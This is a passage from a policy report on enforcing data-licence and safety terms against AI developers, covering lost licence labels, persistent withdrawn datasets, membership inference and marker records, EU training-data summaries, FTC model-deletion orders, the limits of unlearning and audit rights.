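|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets in the audit | 3,717 | 95 | 104 |
| Datasets with a non-commercial licence | 25% | 33% | 32% |
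| Content with a non-commercial dataset licence | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| Content with a restriction on at least one source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Content with a restricted source but a permissive or missing dataset licence | 79% | 55% | 65% |

Restrictions on text datasets often come from OpenAI's terms or similar terms. Restrictions on speech and video datasets often come from YouTube, which supplied about 70% of the content. YouTube prohibits outsiders from crawling its site, even for videos that their makers have released under a permissive licence.

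The 99.8% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because one restricted source is enough for a dataset to count, even if that source supplies only a small part of it. Longpre, Singh and colleagues also leave open whether the terms are enforceable. Still, the gap between the labels and the sources is far too large for these caveats to explain. The restrictions here mostly protect OpenAI's and YouTube's businesses, but a safety term in a source's conditions would be just as easy to miss.

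Bundling can also hide permissions. When a collection mixes datasets that allow commercial use with datasets that forbid it, without listing each one's licence, a cautious developer may have to avoid the whole collection.

### From the model to the application

Developers most often drop the terms of AI-specific licences, such as RAILs and the terms of Meta's Llama models, when they build a model into software. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected the records of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models. They searched GitHub for 9,112 popular models and kept only programs that loaded a model rather than mentioning it in a comment, which left 6,999 models in 136,375 repositories.

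To find where licence terms had been lost, the researchers wrote rules for which licences can lawfully follow which, and counted a conflict wherever an application's licence broke them. They found conflicts in 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and an application, compared with 17.5% of the links between a dataset and a model. In about 85% of these model-to-application conflicts, a permissive licence followed an AI-specific one. Only 0.4% of applications that used a model with an AI-specific licence also had one.

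The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the rules used to interpret the licences. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the rules behind the European Commission's licensing tool to the same stage, the rate was 3.2%, and a set of rules from earlier research gave 1.1%. They attribute the gap to the older rules' poor coverage of AI-specific licences. That is a good reason to write new rules, but it also means the 35.5% largely reflects a judgement about what those licences require of an application.

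Their July 2026 study, *Don't Trust the Label*, used a simpler test. It sorted licences into broad categories and counted a term as lost if its category was missing from the next label. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one stage had no definite licence. In the remaining 87,639 chains, share-alike licences, which require people to release adaptations under the same terms, survived from dataset to application in 739 of 15,678 cases, or 4.7%. Permissive licences survived in 95.1% of cases.

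These numbers are roughly what we would expect if application developers ignored the earlier licences entirely. In the 2025 study, 91% of application licences were permissive. A developer who always picks the MIT licence out of habit will match the terms of every permissive dataset but none of the restrictive ones. Even some of the 739 cases where the terms survived may be coincidences, since a developer can choose a share-alike licence without knowing what the dataset required.

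AI-specific licences were kept more often between dataset and model than between model and application. When a dataset had one, 55.8% of the models trained on it did too, but only 4.2% of applications kept such a licence from their model. StarCoder, BigCode's code-writing model, has a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), and 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence dropped it. For a data holder, this makes a duty to test the model more promising than a ban on harmful uses, because the duty only has to bind the developer that trains the model, not everyone who uses it.

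Other researchers have found similar losses. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, which covers about 2 million models on Hugging Face, reports that licences tend to shift from restrictive to permissive or share-alike terms when developers build one model on another, often in breach of the original licence. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, found at least one licence conflict in 52% of the supply chains behind software that uses language models. However, their definition of a conflict is very broad and includes missing licences and combinations of MIT and Apache 2.0, which developers commonly mix without trouble.

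### Permissive-washing

Developers drop restrictive terms, perhaps because they can be awkward for a business to accept. But developers also neglect permissive licences, which require little more than a copy of the licence text and the owner's copyright notice.

In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) use "permissive washing" to mean labelling something as free to use while leaving out the licence documents. From 124,278 supply chains, they selected the 28,724 with a common permissive licence at every stage and scanned the files for the licence text. It was missing from 96.5% of datasets and 95.8% of models, but only about 8% of applications. Large companies did no better, as only seven of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent organisations had both the licence text and a copyright notice.

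The researchers then took the few datasets and models with complete documents and searched for the same copyright notice at the next stage, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Models kept the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 cases, and applications kept the model's notice in 121 of 2,104, or 5.75%. The dataset figure comes from a tiny sample, and a reworded notice would count as lost. But so few applications kept the notice that rewording is unlikely to explain much of the loss.

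### Why a lost label may not be a breach

Many of these applications probably don't contain the model. A typical program names the model in a line of code, and the user's computer downloads the weights from Hugging Face when the program runs. The developer's MIT licence then covers only their own code. BigScience's RAIL requires people to pass on its use restrictions when they distribute the model or offer it as an online service, and a developer who publishes only that line of code has arguably done neither. The studies would still count the missing licence label as a loss of the model's terms.

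A developer may not have needed the licence to train on a dataset. If a court decides that the training was fair use, ignoring a share-alike term isn't copyright infringement, although it could still break a contract that the developer had accepted. The permissive-washing study expressly leaves open whether a particular dataset's licence binds a particular model. The missing licence texts it reports also seem less serious when the owner chose the label, because a company that marks its own model "MIT" would have trouble suing someone who relied on that label.

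The opposite error is also possible. An application that reproduces a RAIL in full would count as a success in these studies even if its users ignored the licence's bans.

They are also weak evidence about closed developers. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face name their training data, and Jewitt and colleagues also limited their sample to models and applications that other users had marked as favourites. Companies that keep their data and products private don't appear in it. They may comply more often, because they have lawyers and more to lose, or less often, because nobody outside can check.

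A specially written safety duty would be hard to trace with these methods, even if it were public. Of the 765 different licence labels in the July 2026 study, 495 matched no standard licence, and the researchers excluded chains containing those labels. A hospital's own contract would probably be in that group or labelled "other".

### Datasets that outlive their withdrawal

A creator who objects to how people use a dataset can take it down, but this works poorly once others have copies. Peng and colleagues examined 946 papers citing three face and person recognition datasets or their derivatives. Creators had withdrawn two of the three datasets in 2019 after criticism over privacy. These were MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of about 10 million images of 100,000 people, and DukeMTMC, a set of videos recorded on Duke University's campus.

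Researchers kept using MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC after the datasets were taken down. Peng and colleagues sampled a fifth of the citing papers and found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, including derivatives, in papers published in 2020. Their blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, reports that at least 135 papers, many of them at leading conferences, used DukeMTMC after its removal.

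After Microsoft took down the page with the licence for MS-Celeb-1M, its dataset of photographs, the data was still available from two public archives, although the licence prohibited redistribution. The photographs had therefore become easier to find than the terms. Of 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on the dataset, only three repeated the licence's restriction to non-commercial research. Microsoft never clearly told people to stop using the data, and said only that the research challenge was over.

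Later work suggests the problem has continued. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets (2022)* reports that MS-Celeb-1M was still available and that researchers had built new datasets from it to study fairness. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking (2024)* says it is "not uncommon" for withdrawn datasets to remain in use, including in peer-reviewed papers. UK Biobank has a similar problem with downloaded copies that nobody has confirmed deleting.

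Several proposals are meant to make a dataset's withdrawal harder to overlook. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets (2025)* describes a framework under which creators would publish their reasons for the withdrawal and a timetable, and researchers would confirm in future papers that they hadn't used the withdrawn version. *Deprecating Benchmarks (2025)* suggests letting government agencies or industry groups list withdrawn test datasets, since some no longer have anyone maintaining them. Conferences could influence academics by rejecting papers that lack the confirmation, but this would not affect companies that don't publish.

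### Whether the proposed repairs work

Machine-readable licence records would let software compare the terms at each stage and warn a developer of a conflict. Two standards, SPDX and CycloneDX, can describe the whole chain from dataset to application, but according to *Don't Trust the Label*, nothing fills in the records automatically. Hugging Face has a field for a model's training data, but most developers leave it empty. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation* that people mostly write these descriptions by hand, which leads to errors and gaps.

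Through careful research, the Data Provenance Initiative cut the share of datasets without a known licence from about 70% to 31%, but this took legal and AI experts a lot of work. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (Kim, Sohn et al., 2025) argues for using AI to trace datasets on a massive scale, which should be much cheaper. With a complete record, developers would know the terms but wouldn't necessarily follow them. The Initiative's audits didn't test whether developers who saw the corrected licences complied with them.

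There is a little evidence on how developers respond when told about a licence conflict. Wang and colleagues reported 60 apparent conflicts to developers, who confirmed 11 and had fixed eight by the time of the paper. The result is modest, though some of the other reports may have been wrong or still awaiting an answer. Jewitt and colleagues' 2025 prototype could suggest at least one compatible licence for 86.4% of conflicts between models and applications. This counted as a "fix" whether or not a developer adopted the licence.

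Established habits and tools may matter more. In the July 2026 study, copyleft licences like the GPL survived from model to application 39% of the time, about nine times the rate for AI-specific licences. Jewitt and colleagues point out that software developers have had tools for handling the GPL for decades. This is encouraging for standard AI licences, but the comparison is between different groups of developers, and those who use GPL models may keep the licence simply because they like it.

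Gated downloads, which make people register or accept terms before they get the data, give the data holder a list of recipients and proof that each one agreed. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets (2024)* recommends registration because dataset creators struggle to find out who uses their work. *Don't Trust the Label* also recommends gates or contracts for rightsholders who need real compliance, but it does not compare gated datasets with open ones.

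An access gate on a dataset should help most with safety duties on the developer that trains the model, because that developer has to go through it. It is less effective against later users, who can find a reposted copy of the data or download the finished model without going through the gate. The data holder could require the developer to put a similar gate on the model, but would then have to check that the developer did so and that no ungated copies appeared elsewhere.

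## Proving a breach and deleting a model

A data holder that suspects a breach has to show that its data went into the model, find someone whom a court will allow to sue, and obtain a remedy that affects the model itself. The developer has the training records, and the data holder often has access only to the finished model or to a website where it can type in questions.

A developer that signed a licence may admit receiving the data but deny using it in a particular product. That denial can defeat a safety duty as well as a privacy term, because a duty to test models trained on a hospital's records doesn't cover models trained on other data.

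### Testing for records in the training set

A language model usually predicts text from its training set slightly better than similar text from elsewhere. Membership inference, which NIH fears as an attack on privacy, can use this difference as evidence that a model was trained on particular records. The tester scores each record by how well the model predicts it and flags those that score above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of training records that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other records that it flags by mistake.

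Suppose a hospital licensed 1,000 discharge letters to a developer and kept back 1,000 similar ones. It runs the test on the developer's new model, and the test flags 160 of the licensed letters and 100 of the unlicensed ones. If the developer trained on all the licensed letters, the true positive rate is 16% and the false positive rate is 10%.

A flag on any one letter proves little, since 100 of the 260 flagged letters never left the hospital. But the hospital only has to show that the developer used the collection. If the developer had used none of it, the test should have flagged about the same number of letters in each group, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 30. The gap of 60 is therefore good evidence that the developer used the collection.

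This works only if the two groups are alike. If the hospital compares old licensed letters with new ones, the model may predict the new ones worse simply because doctors now prescribe different drugs. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) point out that this mismatch undermines several studies that reported high success rates. A hospital can avoid the problem by setting aside a random sample of letters before it delivers the rest.

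The rates in the example are realistic. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several existing tests detected about 15% to 18% of the training examples at a false positive rate of 10%.

Hayes and colleagues tried a stronger version of the test, which relies on comparison models, to see whether it would do much better. They trained more than 4,000 of these models on web text, with up to a billion weights each. Their measure was the chance that the test scores a random training example above a random example from outside the training data, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With normal training, the test's best result was 0.699, on a model with 85 million weights, and it reached only 0.553 on the largest model. Weaker tests that don't use comparison models often do no better than guessing.

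Repeating data during training makes a model easier to test. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the test's score rose from 0.620 to 0.744. A developer that goes over a hospital's letters several times while adapting a model will therefore probably leave more evidence than one that mixes them once into a huge collection of web pages. The experiments don't show how well the test would work on today's largest models, and a hospital couldn't afford the comparison copies needed to test them.

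A model that reproduces a long, distinctive letter word for word is much stronger evidence. But Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract an example and how easily membership inference could detect it, so a hospital should try both methods.

### Planting marker records

A data holder can make the test easier by planting a marker, an invented record that exists nowhere else. For example, a hospital could generate 1,000 random phrases, put one chosen at random in a fictitious discharge letter, and keep the other 999 secret. If it later suspects a model, it scores all 1,000 phrases. If the model wasn't trained on the hospital's data, the planted phrase has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

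The lottery fixes the false positive rate in advance, so the hospital doesn't have to persuade a court that its comparison letters were similar enough. If each recipient gets a different marker, the result also shows whose copy the model learned from. Genius's hidden apostrophes worked similarly, though they revealed copied text rather than traces in a model.

The model may not memorise a phrase that appears only once. The hospital could repeat it in many letters, but developers often remove duplicates before training. Fictitious patients could also distort medical research unless the hospital tells researchers how to exclude them, which would let a dishonest researcher remove them too. Even a successful marker shows only that the model was trained on a copy of the data, which the developer may have obtained from someone else. It doesn't show whether anyone ran a safety test.

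### What the EU's training-data summaries reveal

The EU AI Act should make some of this investigation unnecessary. Since August 2025, companies that release a new general-purpose model in the EU have had to publish a summary of its training data, using a template from the European Commission. They have until August 2027 to do this for older models. The template covers public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, as well as how the developer handled copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

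It requires very little disclosure about the data that hospitals hold. *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* (Scannell, Moore and Keaveny, 2025) explains that a developer who obtained a private dataset from a third party, without a commercial licence from rightsholders, has to list it only if its use is publicly known. Otherwise a general description is enough. Commercially licensed data also needs little disclosure. A hospital's records might be described only as "medical text", which would neither prove nor rule out a breach.

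The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, can check whether a developer has filled in the template properly, but it won't investigate whether a particular work was in the training set. Scannell and colleagues note that rightsholders still have to prove that a work was used. The Commission suggests that developers answer website owners who ask whether their domains were scraped, but developers may refuse.

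Few developers had published a summary of their training content by January 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one, but found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It graded each document on 242 points, covering its transparency and its usefulness to someone trying to exercise their rights.

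The Swiss Apertus models came top, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model got a D and an F. In response to the template's question about whether it trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The other three summaries scored between C+ and A. One of them, from the image company Bria AI, did well partly because Bria trains only on licensed data, about which the template has few questions. A high grade therefore doesn't mean that a licensor could recognise its own data.

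Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz suggest in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that the large developers were probably taking advantage of the year in which the duty applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it. That year ended on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

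The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may help data holders more than the summaries do, because an employee can reveal which dataset went into which model. UK Biobank, too, learned of the listings for its data from an anonymous email.

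### Who can sue

In the United States, a claimant can demand a developer's internal records during a lawsuit, and those records could establish what the developer trained on. But the claimant usually gets them only if the case survives the developer's first attempt to have it dismissed, which *Dinerstein v. Google* did not.

In 2017 the University of Chicago and Google began a project to predict hospital readmissions and other medical events. The university gave Google the de-identified records of all adult patients treated at its hospital between January 2010 and June 2016, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order*. Matt Dinerstein, an inpatient there in 2015, sued on behalf of the patients. He argued that the university had promised confidentiality in its privacy policy and admission papers. His claims included breach of contract,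 consumer fraud and intrusion on his privacy, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023).

The Seventh Circuit threw out the case in July 2023 because Dinerstein lacked standing. Federal courts hear only claimants who have suffered a real injury, and he had not shown that the transfer harmed him. Bloomberg Law's *Google's AI Health Predictions Project Beats Privacy Challenge* (2023) reports that the court relied on the removal of identifying details from the records. The alleged breach of contract was not enough by itself either. Crisham (2024), in *Is Modern Standing Doctrine Just Calvinball?*, explains that the court also rejected the contract claim for lack of standing. The court therefore never decided whether the university had broken the contract.

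De-identification thus protected the university and Google from the lawsuit, as well as the patients. Andrew Prismall's claim in England over the Royal Free's records failed for a different reason, but both cases show that patients struggle to enforce promises about data when they can't point to individual harm. They would also struggle to enforce a safety duty, because they are not parties to the hospital's contract with the developer.

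The hospital can sue under its own contract, but in federal court it might face the same objection, that it has lost nothing if a developer skips a test and nobody gets hurt. The contract could reduce this risk by making the developer pay for an independent test whenever it fails to run its own. If the developer didn't pay and the hospital had to, the hospital would have lost money. The hospital might also sue in a state court, since those courts aren't bound by the federal rule on standing, but it would still need a remedy that made suing worthwhile.

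### Damages, loss of access and deletion

Damages for a skipped safety test may be close to zero, and the developer keeps the model. Cutting off access can deter a developer that needs new scans every year, but it doesn't affect models it has already trained.

A data licence can require a developer to delete the trained model as well as the data. NIH already requires researchers to give up generative models trained on its restricted genomes when a project closes, and a hospital could write a similar clause into its licence. Without one, the hospital would have to persuade a court to order the model's deletion. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books required it to destroy the files but not its models.

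Deletion also hurts people who did nothing wrong. If 50 clinics use a model to read scans, deleting it means the clinics lose it as well as the developer. When a developer has skipped a test, it would often make more sense to take the model off the market until the developer has run the test, and delete it only if the model fails and the developer can't fix it. A licence can provide for both steps, which at least gives a court definite terms to enforce.

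### What the US Federal Trade Commission ordered

The best-known model deletion orders come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship reviews, traces the remedy to the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that collected Facebook users' data. The order required the company to delete the data and any algorithms that came from it "in whole or in part". The FTC later used similar wording in orders against companies with products of their own.

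| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy | How the FTC would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | It misled users of a photo app about face recognition and kept photos from deactivated accounts | Those photos, face data from users who had not consented, and models built with users' biometric information | Sworn statements, with a right to request records and interviews |
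| WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo (2022) | They collected children's data without parents' permission | The data, unless parents later consented, and models built with it | A sworn statement within 90 days |
| Rite Aid (2023) | It used face recognition in its shops without reasonable safeguards, so staff wrongly accused customers of theft | The images and any algorithms developed from them | Yearly certification by the chief executive |

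The Everalbum order covered models built even partly with the photos. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to destroy them and swear, under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. Lying could lead to prosecution, so the sworn statement should be stronger evidence than the deletion confirmations that UK Biobank collects. But the order didn't require an outside expert to search the company's machines.

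Everalbum renamed itself Paravision and filed a compliance report about a year later. Paravision wrote one sentence about deletion, stating that it had submitted its sworn statements on time. It had closed the photo app in September 2020, before the order took effect, and reported that it now trained the technology it sold on public datasets, images of consenting employees and purchased photos. Since it had found other data by then, losing the old models may not have harmed it much.

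WW had marketed its weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The FTC also obtained a $1.5 million penalty. The order, as quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), again required the destruction of models developed "in whole or in part" with the children's data.

Rite Aid's case is the closest to a safety duty. The FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain had not tested its face recognition for accuracy before using it or regularly monitored it afterwards. The system produced thousands of false matches, which were more likely in shops in mostly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid had to stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years, delete the images and algorithms, and tell third parties to delete theirs. It also had to introduce safeguards for any similar system and stop using any whose risks it couldn't control. Outside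 assessors would examine its information security, but the FTC's announcement doesn't mention an outside check on the deletion.

A data holder can't rely on the FTC to do this for it. The agency chooses its own cases, and it acted in these because companies had deceived or harmed consumers. It would have less reason to step in when a developer breaks a promise to a hospital and no consumer has complained.

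### Whether the FTC still orders deletion

The FTC has become less willing to order deletion. In March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", but said all options remained available (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid the same day without ordering deletion, as it had in an earlier $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney.

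The FTC has not entirely given up on requiring deletion. In September 2025 Alston & Bird reported that a proposed settlement with a toy robot maker would require it to delete children's data that it had collected unlawfully. But the wider policy is moving the other way. The White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes how the FTC then set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, in December 2025. That order banned a review-writing service and didn't concern model deletion, so the decision to set it aside is only indirect evidence about the remedy.

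In 2014 OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company, without a formal agreement or any limits on their use. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. Nobody had accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The settlement didn't lead to these deletions, though publicity may have. They came 12 years after OkCupid shared the photos, and Clarifai didn't say how long it had used the models.

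Even a willing agency or court might hesitate to order the deletion of a large model. Wilf-Townsend (2024), in *Ordering Model Deletion*, argues that deletion would probably be disproportionate in cases such as the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. If a hospital's letters made up a hundred-thousandth of a general model's training data, destroying the whole model would be hard to justify. Deletion is much easier to justify when a developer has built a small diagnostic model almost entirely from one hospital's scans.

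### Removing one dataset's influence

Developers would prefer to keep the model and remove only the disputed data's influence, a process researchers call machine unlearning. The reliable method is to retrain the model from scratch without that data. This may cost many millions for a large model, so researchers have looked for ways to adjust the existing weights instead.

Teaching a model to refuse questions about the data is much easier, but it leaves the knowledge in the model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object that many papers call this unlearning. They would reserve the word for methods that leave a model roughly indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. That is the right standard for a data holder, but it's hard to check, because a direct comparison requires the retrained model that the developer was trying to avoid paying for.

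The adjustments may also disappear when the developer compresses the model. Companies often round each weight to one of a few values, only 16 with 4-bit rounding, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Most unlearning methods change each weight very little. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that in a model with eight billion weights, the typical change was about 0.000001, while the rounding steps were about 0.00084 wide. A change that small almost never moves a weight to a different step, so rounding restores the old model nearly exactly.

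*QUAIL* (2026) found that after standard unlearning methods, more than 99.9% of weights still rounded to the same values as before, and that rounding brought back over 80% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge in some settings. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven methods and saw the same problem in models that had passed a check before compression. Rounding to 8 bits did not cause it, but no method could forget thoroughly, keep the model useful and survive 4-bit rounding all at once. A data holder should therefore test the compressed version that customers use.

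Newer unlearning methods survive rounding better. *Forgetting That Sticks* proposes concentrating the change in the few weights that matter most, so that each one moves far enough to survive rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its own method kept word-for-word memorisation low after 4-bit rounding, with a score of 0.87 for a set of books and 5.79 for news articles. The model could still answer some questions about the material, although a model that had never trained on it might manage that too. These results are encouraging for a publisher worried about copied passages, but they are weaker evidence that the data no longer influences the model at all.

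A licence could avoid much of the difficulty by controlling when the developer adds the data. Suppose a developer spends 10 million training a general model and then 200,000 adapting it to a hospital's letters. If it has kept a copy of the weights from before the second stage, it can return to them and lose only the 200,000. If it mixed the letters in at the beginning, it would have to spend the 10 million again. The hospital could therefore require the developer to use its data only in the last stage and keep the earlier copy.

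However, neither unlearning nor going back to an earlier copy remedies a breach of a safety duty. If the model was dangerous because nobody tested it, it may be just as dangerous without the hospital's letters.

### What a useful audit right would contain

An audit right that covers only data handling won't show whether anyone tested the model. To detect a breach of a safety duty, the licensor needs the right to audit the model and its tests.

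| What the developer might do | What the auditor would need |
|---|---|
| Skip the test | Dated logs and raw results, including failed runs |
| Test one version and release another | Digital fingerprints of the tested and released weights |
| Run a weak test | The full test settings, and a right to have an outside laboratory repeat it |
| Leave a model off its list | Training records, computing bills and interviews with staff |
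| Hide an incident | Incident reports and customer complaints |

The Everalbum order is a useful pattern for the rest. The company had to produce records within ten days of a written request and let the FTC interview any willing member of staff. It had to create compliance records for ten years and keep each one for five. The FTC could pose as a customer without warning. A hospital could ask for all of these terms in a contract, and should add that the developer's employees may report a skipped test to the hospital without breaking their confidentiality agreements. The right to inspect would need to last as long as the developer offers the model, and the contract should treat refusing an inspection as a breach.

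Written records matter because an auditor who arrives years later can verify little from a manager's memory of a conversation. Rite Aid had been under an FTC data security order since 2010, but the FTC alleged that the company carried out many of its checks on suppliers orally and had no documents to support them.

Data holders do not appear to have the staff for this kind of audit. NIH has relied largely on researchers' own reports, and UK Biobank estimated that it would need 80 people just to check the files leaving its platform. Neither seems to employ a team that tests models for dangerous abilities. Even the EU's AI evaluation unit, which has legal powers that a hospital lacks, had only 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

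But a hospital wouldn't need to audit every licensee. In the earlier example, testing became cheaper for the developer than skipping the test once the chance of detection exceeded 10%. If the hospital audits a random quarter of its licensees each year and an audit catches a skipped test half the time, the chance of detection is 12.5%. With 20 licensees, the hospital would do five audits a year. If each one takes three specialists two weeks, they add up to 30 weeks of work, which is less than one full-time job.

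No single employee is likely to have all the necessary skills, so the hospital would do better to hire an outside laboratory for those weeks. The developer could pay, but the hospital should choose the laboratory and receive the results directly.
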